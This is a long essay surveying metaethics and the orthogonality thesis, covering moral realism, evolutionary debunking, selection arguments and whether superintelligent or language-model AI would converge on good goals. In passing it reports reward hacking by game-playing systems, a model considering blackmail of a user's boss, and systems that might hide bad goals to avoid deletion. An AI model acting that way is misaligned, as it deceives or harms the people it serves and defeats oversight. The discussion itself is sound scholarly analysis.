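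Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher at Princeton, proposed the theory that depends most on agreement. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that Anna has a reason to oppose executions only if all fully rational agents would want a person in her position to oppose them. On his view, if even one fully rational Caligula wanted people in his position to torture their prisoners, nobody in that position would have a reason not to torture them, however much they hated torture.

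Smith was optimistic that rational agents would agree. He observed that people who argue about morality tend to move toward agreement. In *The Moral Problem*, he explains this as convergence on "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths" (quoted in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*), truths that people can discover by thought alone. But these people all belong to one species, while Smith's theory requires agreement among all fully rational creatures. Sobel (1999) argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith justifies neither his claim that reasons require convergence nor his confidence that it would happen.

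The philosopher Gilbert Harman had proposed a counterexample, a successful criminal who sees no reason to spare his victims and doesn't seem to be reasoning badly. Smith replied that the criminal is intellectually arrogant, because he keeps his opinion when almost everybody disagrees with him. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* finds this reply inadequate. Since Smith requires unanimity among fully rational people, just one with no desire to act morally would be enough to cast doubt on moral facts. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says that his book gave the wrong account of how reason can criticise what people want for its own sake, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency. That brings him closer to the constitutivists, who have their own difficulties with Caligula.

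Parfit made a more limited claim in *On What Matters* (2011). He predicted that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He admitted that if we had strong reasons to expect deep conflict even then, it would be hard to defend the view that we can recognise truths about what matters. A paperclip maximiser doesn't threaten this prediction, because it has no use for normative concepts. The prediction would be in serious trouble if a thoughtful alien used our concepts and approved of murder. Parfit could say that something must be distorting the alien's judgement, but he would need evidence of this besides the alien's opinion of murder. Otherwise, nothing could ever show his prediction to be wrong.

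David Lewis's theory of value allows for minds that we cannot persuade to share our values. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, above all after imagining it as fully as possible. To value something, in his sense, is to want to want it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Lewis left open who "we" are. If all human beings have the same dispositions, the same things are values for all of them. If the Space Cannibals would still want to enjoy killing after fully imagining it from the victim's side, killing is a value for them but not for us. Lewis accepted that this might be less than people strictly mean by "value", but thought it was close enough to deserve the name.

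The philosopher David Enoch defends a form of moral realism that does not require all minds to agree. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he argues that some moral truths do not depend on anybody's attitudes and are not natural facts of the kind that science studies. He calls this view robust realism. It implies that an alien who approves of murder is wrong, and would still be wrong if every mind in the universe agreed with him. Enoch can therefore reject the second premise of the argument against moral realism, but he still has to explain how we could know that the alien is the one who is wrong.

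### "Right" as the name of a fixed standard

Yudkowsky also denies that moral truth has to persuade everyone, but he does not think it exists apart from the natural world. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he compares "right" with the word "sexy". We can treat "sexy" as a relation between a person and an admirer, so the answer depends on the admirer. Or we can fix one admirer's taste and ask only whether a person meets that standard. He thinks "right" works in the second way. When he calls an action right, he applies a particular standard. He can't write it out in full, but it covers, among other things, whether anybody died, whether people are happy, and whether they control their own lives. It also includes the arguments that would change his mind if he heard them.

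Such a standard can have correct answers even if rightness is not a physical property of objects. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that looks at any group of objects and automatically sees the remainder after division by five. To this mind, 17 stones look "2-ish". The stones have no extra physical property of 2-ishness, but 2 is still the correct remainder. If somebody took a drug that made 17 stones look 3-ish, the remainder would not change. In the same way, a pill that made Gandhi want to kill people would not make killing right, because "right" refers to the standard he uses now.

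Arbital later developed the idea under the name "extrapolated volition". If a friend asks for orange juice and you find only lemonade in the fridge, you may bring the lemonade because you expect they would ask for it if they knew what you know. Similarly, the theory says that what is right for us to do is what we would conclude if we knew more, considered more arguments, and understood and controlled ourselves better. It has to rely on our own standards for good arguments to exclude influences that change a mind without giving it a reason, such as a spinning pattern that scrambles the viewer's brain.

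On this theory, a paperclip maximiser can know what is right and ignore it. We and the maximiser don't disagree about what is right or about how to make the most paperclips. Arbital describes the theory as a form of moral realism, since some moral claims are true and a person can be mistaken about them. That is fair, but a realist like Enoch also wants to say that the alien has the wrong standard. Yudkowsky can only say that the alien's standard is not the one we call "right", and the alien can say the same about ours using his own word.

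The theory also leaves open whether human beings mean the same thing by moral words. If three people find a pie, the idea of giving each a third will occur to all of them. Yudkowsky says that this division is fair even if one of them insists on having the whole pie, because fairness is not "what everyone thinks is fair". He hopes that Anna and Ben, who have similar brains, are both trying to apply nearly the same standard when they argue about executions. If they aren't, they might find, even with unlimited time to think, that they had meant different things by "wrong". And if Anna's own values diverged the more she thought about them, it is unclear whether "right" would refer to anything when she used it.

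### Do we disagree with the aliens?

Yudkowsky's theory faces a well-known objection to views that identify rightness with some natural property. The objection adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. When we say "water is H₂O" and a visitor from Twin Earth says "water is not H₂O", both statements are true, because they are about different liquids.

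The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons moved the example to Moral Twin Earth, a planet where people use moral words differently. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains their argument using a theory on which "right" refers to whatever property governs our practices of praise and blame. Suppose that for us this property is producing the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is obeying certain strict duties. If the theory is correct, a human who calls a lie right and a visitor who calls it wrong are talking about different properties and don't really disagree, like the two people talking about water. But most readers feel that the human and the visitor do disagree, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that "right" doesn't get its meaning the way "water" does.

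*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers think this objection makes any theory it applies to hopeless. Jackson and Pettit propose in *Moral Functionalism* that "right" refers to the property that plays a certain role in folk morality, the theory of right and wrong implicit in ordinary moral thinking. Horgan and Timmons have used a version of the objection directly against Jackson's functionalism. The objection probably applies to Yudkowsky's theory too, since Arbital lists Jackson's functionalism among its closest relatives.

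How much this matters depends on who the visitors are. *Moral Kombat* (Elliott and Isserow 2024) describes people who call an action "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and who say that doing what is "obligatory" helps them lose fat. Most of us would think they were talking about fitness. We strongly feel that we really disagree with the visitors only when they use their words much as we use ours, to decide what to do and to override other concerns. So Yudkowsky seems right that we have no moral disagreement with a paperclip maximiser, but the objection is harder to dismiss for aliens who hold trials and blame one another.

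The objection also depends on readers' intuitions. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that these were unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in a reply, *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Elliott and Isserow accept the intuition but deny that it shows the two sides mean the same thing. They point out that people can disagree without contradicting each other. Suppose Kano knows that a match will start when it next rains, sees storm clouds to the east and says "The match will begin soon". Sonya replies "The wind is blowing from the west". Both statements could be true, but Sonya plainly thinks that Kano is wrong about the match.

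They apply this to giving to charity. Sonya says it is obligatory and Kano, now a visitor from another world, says it isn't. Suppose each statement is true in the speaker's own sense of "obligatory". Sonya also believes people usually have weighty reasons to give that are unrelated to self-interest, and Kano believes they don't. So Sonya and Kano disagree about people's reasons, whatever "obligatory" means on each planet.

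This works if Sonya and Kano mean the same thing by "weighty reasons". Elliott and Isserow argue that someone could understand reasons, and what they add up to, without having any moral concepts. That is plausible, but if each community's habits determine what "obligatory" means, they might also determine what counts as a weighty reason, and the problem would return. Other philosophers say the two sides disagree in what they want. A human and a Space Cannibal certainly disagree in this sense about what should happen to the human. But two sides can have conflicting desires without either being mistaken, so this account doesn't help a realist who wants to say that the cannibal is wrong.

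None of these answers would bring the two sides' goals any closer. If their words mean different things, the human could learn the alien's language and agree that killing humans is "right" in the alien sense. They would then accept all the same statements, but the alien would still try to kill her.

### Are we the ones who are mistaken?

In *Is Morality Given?*, Subhan asks Obert whether the Space Cannibals might be right about murder, and humans born unable to see it, if moral truth is independent of everybody's preferences. Obert thinks this is unlikely. Subhan replies that love looks exactly like something natural selection would produce in animals that raise helpless young. If morality has nothing to do with human nature, he says, it is a remarkable coincidence that love turned out to be good.

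Sharon Street gave a detailed version of this argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts from the claim that natural selection strongly influenced what humans value. People everywhere tend to think they have reason to protect their children and return favours, and ancestors who thought so left more descendants. A realist who holds that moral truths are independent of our attitudes must then say whether those truths had anything to do with this process.

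- If they had nothing to do with it, it would be extraordinary luck if our values were anywhere near the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
- If they did, the obvious explanation is that our ancestors could perceive moral truths, and that this helped them to survive. Street thinks this is bad science, because a simpler explanation is available. Parents who believed they should feed their children fed them, and the children lived, whether or not the belief was true.

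Street concludes that things are valuable because creatures value them, so there was no independent truth that evolution could have led us to miss. A commenter under *Is Morality Given?* goes further, arguing that once we can explain why murder seems wrong to us without mentioning moral truth, its seeming wrong is no evidence of an independent morality. This would be correct if moral truth and natural selection were completely unrelated, but some realists deny that they are.

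Enoch's reply is of this kind. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive, such as the belief that they should look after their children, so it pushed them towards beliefs that were, on the whole, true. Our beliefs can then match the moral truth without a wild coincidence, even if nobody ever perceived that truth.

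Critics object that Enoch assumes a moral truth in order to show that we can know moral truths. A Space Cannibal could make the same argument by assuming that killing is good and concluding that his species was lucky to evolve a taste for it. Enoch has shown that a realist can give a consistent account of why our values are roughly right, but the cannibal's account is equally consistent, and someone who belonged to neither species would have no reason to prefer ours.

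Other realists appeal to reason. Evolution gave us the ability to do far more mathematics than our ancestors needed, and perhaps we can reason our way past our evolved values as well. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that evolution does not readily explain the principle that everyone's good counts equally, since it favours concern for relatives and allies. Street replies that people always test one value against others, and if evolution influenced all of them, reasoning has no value free of that influence to start from. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would say that impartiality is such a value, and they might be right, but the cannibals may not find it obvious.

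In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky defends starting from the ways of reasoning we already have. He asks why he should trust Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and admits that he can only answer by using a brain that already relies on it. Some possible minds reason in the opposite way to us and expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. Asked why they keep using a method that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before, which they take as evidence that it will work next time. No argument that starts without assumptions will correct them. Yudkowsky thinks we should still examine our own methods, using the best ones we have, and change any that do badly.

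He distinguishes this from believing a sheet of paper that says "Everything on this sheet is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". A person who examines how such a sheet could come to be accurate finds no reason to trust it. When he examines his brain in the same way, he finds that natural selection would quickly have removed creatures that couldn't learn from experience, so he has some reason to trust his brain about facts.

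This is a good answer to anyone who says we may not use our own values to judge the cannibals'. But it doesn't answer Street's argument against robust realism. When we look at where our factual beliefs came from, we find a process that punished mistakes, e.g. by killing people who misjudged the edge of a cliff. But the process that gave us our values rewarded having descendants, and for Enoch that isn't what makes a moral belief true. Yudkowsky avoids the problem because he thinks "right" names a standard that evolution happened to give us, so it is no coincidence that we have some idea of what it requires. The cannibals would know just as well what their own standard requires.

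### Could the truth leave us cold?

A robust realist must also accept that the moral truth might not appeal to us. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines people discovering that they ought, above all else, to make as much helium as possible. They have followed the proof and understand everything about helium, but they still don't care about it. Some of them might build helium factories anyway, but only out of duty.

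Carlsmith distinguishes three views by what they imply about minds that cannot be persuaded. A paperclip maximiser illustrates the difference, if we assume that any independent moral truth requires helping others to flourish.

| View | What should a paperclip maximiser do? | What would it want if it understood everything? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism on which understanding need not motivate | Help others to flourish | Paperclips |
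| Realism on which full understanding always motivates | Help others to flourish | To help others to flourish |
| Anti-realism on which we should do what we would want if we understood everything | Make paperclips | Paperclips |

The helium case is possible only on the view in the top row. If that view is true, people could reason perfectly and still never come to value doing what they ought to do. The anti-realist avoids this but has to say that the paperclip maximiser should make paperclips, much as Street says that a coherent Caligula has a reason to torture people. Yudkowsky combines parts of both views. He would say that turning people into paperclips is wrong and that the machine will never care. But he can rule out the helium case for human beings, because making helium could be right, in our sense of the word, only if we would come to value it after enough thought.

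Only the realism in the middle row implies that every mind would come to want the same thing if it understood enough. Carlsmith finds this the most natural kind of realism and also the hardest to make sense of. Other facts change what we do by connecting with something we already want, as a weather forecast matters to someone who wants to stay dry. The truth about what is good would have to create a new desire in a mind that had no existing desire for it to connect with, and Carlsmith thinks realists of this kind would do best to admit they have no idea how it could.

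## Arguments about which goals capable minds will tend to have

Even if a paperclip maximiser is possible, an engineer can't infer from that what the next AI system will want. Two groups expect very intelligent machines to end up with similar goals. Some moral realists think that a clever enough machine would discover what is good and pursue it. The other group thinks that competition will remove machines with the wrong goals, whatever those machines believe about morality. Both groups usually present their case as an attack on the orthogonality thesis.

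### The weak form and the strong form

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that each can vary independently of the other. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, so a mind can be highly intelligent in this sense and still have terrible goals.

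Arbital distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that, for any achievable goal, some possible agent pursues it effectively. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or more complicated than the goal requires.

Arbital supports the strong form by imagining aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would remember to eat, and study metals if that helped. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake can work out which plans produce the most in the same way, so it should do at least as well as we would.

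The example shows that paperclips are easy to pursue, but a commenter under the article objected that it doesn't show that the goal is easy to hold. The people the aliens pay still have ordinary human values and make paperclips for the money. Another kind of mind might find it harder to keep paperclips as its only ultimate goal while it became more intelligent. The commenter also suggested that a theorem might rule out certain goals for very intelligent minds.

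### Armstrong's three steps

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as "I want to be much less efficient", and goals so complicated that a description of them would fill five planets. He then argues in three steps, from agents that exist only in theory to agents people might build.

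Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that pursues any reward signal its designer chooses. No computer could run AIXI, but he imagines a similar agent, with unlimited resources, designing a smaller machine to pursue its goal in our world. If the agent succeeded, the smaller machine would be possible. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible for some goal must say that a whole society could work on one for a million years and fail. Armstrong calls this an extraordinarily strong claim. But it follows from the simpler claim that no efficient machine can have that goal, so it will not surprise anyone who already believes that.

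Armstrong's second step concerns machines about as capable as people. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and if we could copy a human brain, we could copy its goals. To go beyond human goals, he points out that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything, without becoming any less intelligent. He proposes building a similar threat into the machine. A simple component would measure progress towards some goal and punish the rest of the system when progress was poor. The machine would then pursue any goal the component could measure, at least until the rest of the system found a way to disable it.

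For superhuman machines, he relies on an "Oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about the world. An ordinary AI whose goal is to make paperclips could use the Oracle to find which of its options would produce the most. Together, the two would act as a superhuman paperclip maximiser. So anyone who thinks superhuman machines can have only a few goals must also think that nobody could build an Oracle, or that it would stop working when somebody used it for the wrong purpose.

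Armstrong describes two ways his conclusion could be false. There might be large categories of goals that no superintelligence built by people could have, or all such superintelligences might share a small set of goals. He thinks the second is very unlikely, and repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that his arguments are weaker against the first.

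### From possible to likely

These claims have different implications for the AI systems that people actually build.

| Claim | What it implies about actual AI systems |
|---|---|
| Weak form: some possible agent pursues any achievable goal effectively | Intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals |
| Strong form: such an agent needs no special complication or handicap | Bad goals need not make a machine less capable |
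| Armstrong's claim: if people can build superhuman AI, they can build it with almost any goal | The result depends on what developers do |
| Independence: a machine's intelligence is no evidence about its goals | A very intelligent machine is no more likely to have good goals than a stupid one |

Only the last claim is about probability, and none of the others supports it. No law of physics stops manufacturers from building a car that speeds up when the driver presses the brake, but buyers don't need to worry much about this, because manufacturers don't want such cars and know how to avoid making them. Similarly, even the strong form is compatible with nearly every AI having the same goal. Arbital uses "pragmatic inevitability" for the claim that almost all practical ways of building AI lead to machines that behave as though they share some particular goal, perhaps among others.

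*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, then use it to support claims about what is probable. The essay's author polled 16 people, and 14 answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. When the author worded the question differently, 10 of 13 chose an answer about possibility.

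A common version of this mistake is to conclude that an AI will almost certainly have an unsafe goal because only a tiny share of all possible goals would be safe for human beings. This would follow if developers picked goals at random. Almost every string of 500 letters is gibberish, but almost every page in a library makes sense, because writers don't choose letters at random. However, AI developers may not know how to give a machine the goals they intend, whereas writers know how to say what they mean.

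The essay lists several reasons why intelligent machines might tend to have humane goals. Nearly all developers want them to. Copying evolved brains might be the easiest way to build an AI. Perhaps a machine can't model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. There are also reasons to expect less welcome tendencies. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human values. If so, early AI systems would tend to have simple goals rather than humane ones.

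Armstrong says that for AI developers, the thesis is mainly a warning that they can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals. If the realist argument for convergence works, it would make this warning unnecessary.

### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

The realist argument runs as follows:

1. Some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks.
2. A mind far more intelligent than any human being would find out which things these are.
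3. Once it knew, it would want to pursue the good ones.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent mind would have good goals.

People who defend the second step often compare morality with mathematics. A machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus and that there are no married bachelors, though it could not learn either by observation. It would be odd if its general ability to reason failed only in ethics. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet some humans have worked out that it is silly to ignore one's future pain just because it will come on a Tuesday.

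Unlike a mistake in arithmetic, a mistaken moral view can be consistent without making a machine's predictions any worse. Freivogel's simulations show how reflection from different starting points can lead to different sets of opinions, each internally consistent. If several such sets exist, a machine that searches for consistency may settle on a false one.

The man who ignores Tuesdays is also a problem for the third step. In Parfit's story, he already knows that the pain will be real and his own. If he is irrational, as Parfit thought, the cause isn't a lack of information or cleverness, so making him cleverer would not obviously cure him. A machine could be superb at science and engineering and have the same defect.

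### Dung's replies

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung answers two arguments against the orthogonality thesis. The first is that intelligence includes moral reasoning. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that if humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence can too, and it should notice that paperclips are not worth so much trouble. Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers without caring about their conclusions. It might be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

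People do seem to change their ultimate goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests, not very convincingly, that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. A hunger striker is still hungry, but she has put something else above food, and it seems strange to say that food was her final goal all along. Dung also suggests, more convincingly, that reasoning may affect the goals of humans but not those of machines, because the two get their goals in different ways.

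The philosopher Peter Railton has a version of the first argument that Dung's reply does not fully answer. Railton suggested in 2020 that a mind may learn to respond to evidence and to ethically important features of a situation together, so that removing one ability would damage the other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, and responding to these features includes caring about them, a machine would acquire decent goals as it became intelligent, rather than becoming a paperclip maximiser that someone must then try to persuade.

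Dung's best evidence against this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system is trained by earning points according to a rule called a reward function. Developers can reward almost anything they can measure, and the system becomes good at earning the reward. Some systems trained on video games became skilled without coming to use their skill for anything better. They found a flaw in the scoring and went round in circles forever, collecting points, instead of playing the game as their designers intended.

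But a video game is much simpler than the real world, and Dung acknowledges that nobody knows whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of difficult real tasks under an arbitrary reward function. He also assumes that the reward function determines what the system ultimately wants. A trained system may instead end up wanting something other than its reward, just as natural selection favors having descendants but produced people who use contraception.

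The second argument comes from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician. It assumes that there are moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is moved to do it. If all three assumptions are true, it seems that a superintelligence would be moved to do what is right. Each assumption has many supporters. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. But if the same people answered both questions, as few as about 6% may have held both views, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

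In reply, Dung grants the strongest common form of internalism but denies that it helps. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, not a prediction about what a clever mind will do. If a machine says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist concludes that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting."

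Häggström could answer that a machine incapable of sincere moral judgement would lack some knowledge, and so would not be a superintelligence. But then he would need to show that lacking this knowledge would make the machine worse at something else, such as building factories or deceiving people. Otherwise we would have to fear a machine that is as dangerous as a superintelligence but does not count as one.

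### Minds that last

Selection arguments rely on the fact that minds with certain goals tend not to last. A machine that wanted above all to be switched off would soon be gone, so few of the remaining machines would share its goal. This kind of argument does not require the machine to discover any moral truths.

Goals might also disappear more slowly. Imagine two kinds of AI that earn money, buy computers and run copies of themselves. One kind grows by 5% a year. The other spends some of its income on paperclips and grows by 4%. If they start out equal in number, the first kind will be 2.6 times as numerous after 100 years and about 14,000 times as numerous after 1,000. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an online essay, makes this argument without the numbers. It compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long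 time, but eventually a small disturbance will knock it over, and it will not right itself.

The argument has an important gap, because a patient paperclip maximiser could make no paperclips for 1,000 years, grow by 5% like its rivals, and start turning things into paperclips once it had no competitors left. Until then, selection could not favour a machine that wanted only to grow over one that was growing for the sake of paperclips. So competition gives us reason to expect the surviving machines to protect themselves and gather resources, but much less reason to expect them to value survival for its own sake.

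Similar reasoning applies to cooperation. A commenter under *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* suggested that cooperation would be a "convergent" value for minds whose entire world was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each decide whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose that each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. After every round there is a probability d that they will play again. Ben cooperates until Anna cheats him, and then he cheats forever. Anna can expect:

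- If she always cooperates: 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)
- If she always cheats: 5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

The first total is at least as large as the second whenever d is 1/2 or more. So Anna should cooperate if she is likely enough to meet Ben again, even if she cares only about points.

That last condition makes the result disappointing for anyone who hopes for moral convergence. A machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants stamps could cooperate for centuries without either coming to care about the other. Armstrong remarks that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once that no longer served a purpose. The result also depends on the players being able to hurt each other. If Anna could take everything Ben has and end the game, she would have no future rounds to worry about. Machines might therefore treat one another fairly but humans very badly. Even between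 equals, cooperation isn't inevitable, because if Ben always cheats, Anna does best by cheating too.

Selection sometimes turns a means into an end. Humans probably evolved friendship because it was useful, but most people do not drop a friend as soon as the friend stops being useful. An animal that likes its companions may do better than one that has to calculate the benefit of each favour. Machines might similarly come to value cooperation for its own sake, if doing so took fewer resources or worked more reliably than calculating the benefit each time.

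Human developers also decide which machines survive. A commenter under *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that if AI progressed very slowly and people deleted every system that misbehaved, there would be evolutionary pressure towards friendliness, provided the systems were not deceptive. If they were, the same deletions would favour machines that hide their bad goals well.

### The cost of a narrow goal

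*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from April 2026, tries to answer the example of the patient paperclip maximiser. Its author accepts that such a machine is possible, that intelligence does not imply human morality, and that no argument persuades every mind. But he or she argues that keeping a narrow goal puts a machine at a disadvantage even when it is not acting on that goal. The machine would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and refuse improvements to itself that threatened the goal, while competing against machines that simply wanted to become more capable. The author, who draws on the philosopher Nick Land, expects the winners to value intelligence itself.

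The essay offers human beings as partial evidence that values can change a great deal as intelligence grows. An urge to explore the next valley has somehow led to maps of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and a desire for status has led people to ruin their lives over chess. But these examples don't make intelligence a more likely end point for values, because people have also used their intelligence to produce better food and more comfortable beds.

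In the comments, one critic said that the essay attacked a claim nobody had made, since even the strong form is about what an engineer with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, not what competition would produce. This is a fair reading of Arbital, although the essay's question matters more for forecasting. Another critic questioned the essay's suggestion that a reflective machine would abandon a goal once it saw that the goal was an accident of training, since we know that our own values are accidents of evolution and most of us still love our children. A third pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, so small programs that copied themselves quickly might likewise defeat large, intelligent ones.

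The author admits that much depends on whether a machine with a narrow goal needs to win only once. If it gained control of the world before competition had removed its goal, it would have no rivals left to exploit its inefficiency. The author replies that it would still have to repair itself, watch its descendants and prepare for threats it could not foresee. That is true, but it could do these things somewhat inefficiently and still survive, much as a company with no competitors can survive bad management.

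Paul Christiano, who doubted Arbital's confidence in the thesis, also gave a simple model of how inefficiency affects the outcome of a race. Suppose two projects are racing to shape the future and the more productive one wins. Luck typically changes each project's productivity by a factor of two. If one project has a 5% handicap, the logarithm of the ratio of its productivity to its rival's has a mean of ln 0.95 ≈ −0.05 and a standard deviation of √2 × ln 2 ≈ 0.98. Its chance of winning is therefore about 48%. On the same assumptions, a project half as productive as its rival would win about 24% of the time, and one a tenth as productive about 1%. So a small handicap would hardly affect which goals survive a single race, but a large one would nearly decide it. Christiano warned that people can easily convince themselves that a method is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001%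 as effective.

Christiano thinks the strong form of orthogonality could fail in several ways. A large machine might need constant effort to stop its internal parts from multiplying for their own benefit, and a machine with undemanding values could save some of that effort. Some useful methods might work only by optimising the machine's sensory input, so redirecting them towards anything else would always use up some of its resources. Complicated goals might need more work than simple ones at every level of the machine's behaviour. He calls these guesses, but they all favour machines that aim to spread or have simple goals. Human values are not simple or aimed at spreading, so he thinks most plausible failures would be bad news.

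### Values copied from people

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of selection. Living things die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves, so natural selection has given them internal substitutes for the test of survival. For example, an animal spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter, before the poison can kill it. In Heylighen's view, human values are a huge collection of such substitutes, many of which conflict, and no single utility function could replace them.

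He argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no such needs and so no drive to survive or dominate. They learn to continue texts that people have written, which contain human values as well as knowledge. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He thinks there is no chance that a very intelligent model asked to design a paperclip factory would propose human flesh as a raw material.

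Heylighen doubts that any machine could pursue a single goal intelligently, because there are too many possibilities to examine. A chess player with 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. An intelligent mind has to ignore almost all possibilities, and Heylighen thinks it needs a rich set of values to identify the relevant ones. If he is right, Armstrong's Oracle could not make its predictions without values of its own.

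But chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because Deep Blue beat the world champion with the single goal of winning, although it examined only a tiny fraction of the possible games. A machine with one goal may therefore find very good plans, even when there are too many possibilities for any machine to find the best plan by checking them all. Chess is far simpler than the real world, as Heylighen would reply, but a machine might use the same rough knowledge of the real world for many different goals.

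His confidence in language models also fits badly with his own examples. He accepts that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he wants developers to train models against this. If such training is necessary, learning from human texts has not been enough to stop models from considering harmful plans.

Even if Heylighen is right about language models, they would share many human values because they copied them from training texts that humans wrote. Hume similarly thought that people agree about morals because they share a mental constitution. If Space Cannibals trained a model on their own literature, it would presumably share their values, including their acceptance of auctions for the right to tear out an offender's throat.

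The AI researcher known as davidad is also hopeful about current systems. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he recalls that the idea of a paperclip maximiser came to seem more coherent to him after the Go-playing program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, which showed him that a machine could acquire strategic skill without any wisdom. He now thinks that AI systems understand human values and can examine themselves well enough that we are probably "in the right basin", though he does not mean that they are already flawless.

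### Norms that strangers could guess

Very different minds might be able to work out some of the same moral rules. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, looks for such rules. He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate without talking. If Anna and Ben lose each other in a railway station, each may go to the big clock, because each expects the other to think of it.

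Critch imagines a similar game about morality. A very diverse population of intelligent beings hears a moral question, and each tries to give the same answer as the others. They cannot rely on the customs of any one species, but they know that the others have heard the same question, and they know something about the pressures to survive and grow that shape successful civilisations. Roughly, an answer has Schelling goodness if these beings would converge on it. "Stealing is bad" is a plausible example, since a civilisation whose members constantly robbed each other would find it hard to build anything.

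This improves on asking what everybody wants, because the players can have very different desires and still predict one another. But the result depends on the question's wording. A commenter under *Schelling Goodness* imagined a civilisation that steals happily from outsiders. Its members might agree that "stealing is bad" is the expected answer and still find the question unnatural, because it combines stealing from one's own group with stealing from outsiders. If we asked about each separately, they might expect everyone to call the first bad and the second good. A population of rival civilisations might not agree on the second answer.

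There is also doubt about how much morality strangers could share. *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether goodness is a concept that different minds would naturally discover, includes the thesis that neither humans nor language models have found such a concept yet. On this view, our moral intuitions work fairly well close to ordinary experience but fail badly outside it. If so, the players in Critch's game might agree about theft but be unable to predict the others' views on, for example, a single being with power over all the rest.

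Where the players agree, their agreement could be useful. Two civilisations that had never met could each expect the other to regard unprovoked attack as bad, which might help them trade instead of fighting. But the game only requires the players to match each other's answers. A paperclip maximiser could play it extremely well, since predicting other minds would help it make paperclips, and playing would give it no reason to change its goals.

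## Surveys and history on whether human values converge

Humans should be an easy case for convergence, because they share a biology and all grow up among other people. If they don't move towards the same terminal values, it would be surprising if argument could bring every possible mind to agree. Even if humans do converge, argument may not have had much to do with it.

### What sixty societies approve of

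C. S. Lewis believed that human morality has been broadly similar across cultures and periods. As Carlsmith notes, the quotations that Lewis collected in an appendix to *The Abolition of Man* illustrate this claim but do not establish it. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for counterexamples more systematically. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they predicted that seven kinds of cooperative behaviour would count as good in every culture.

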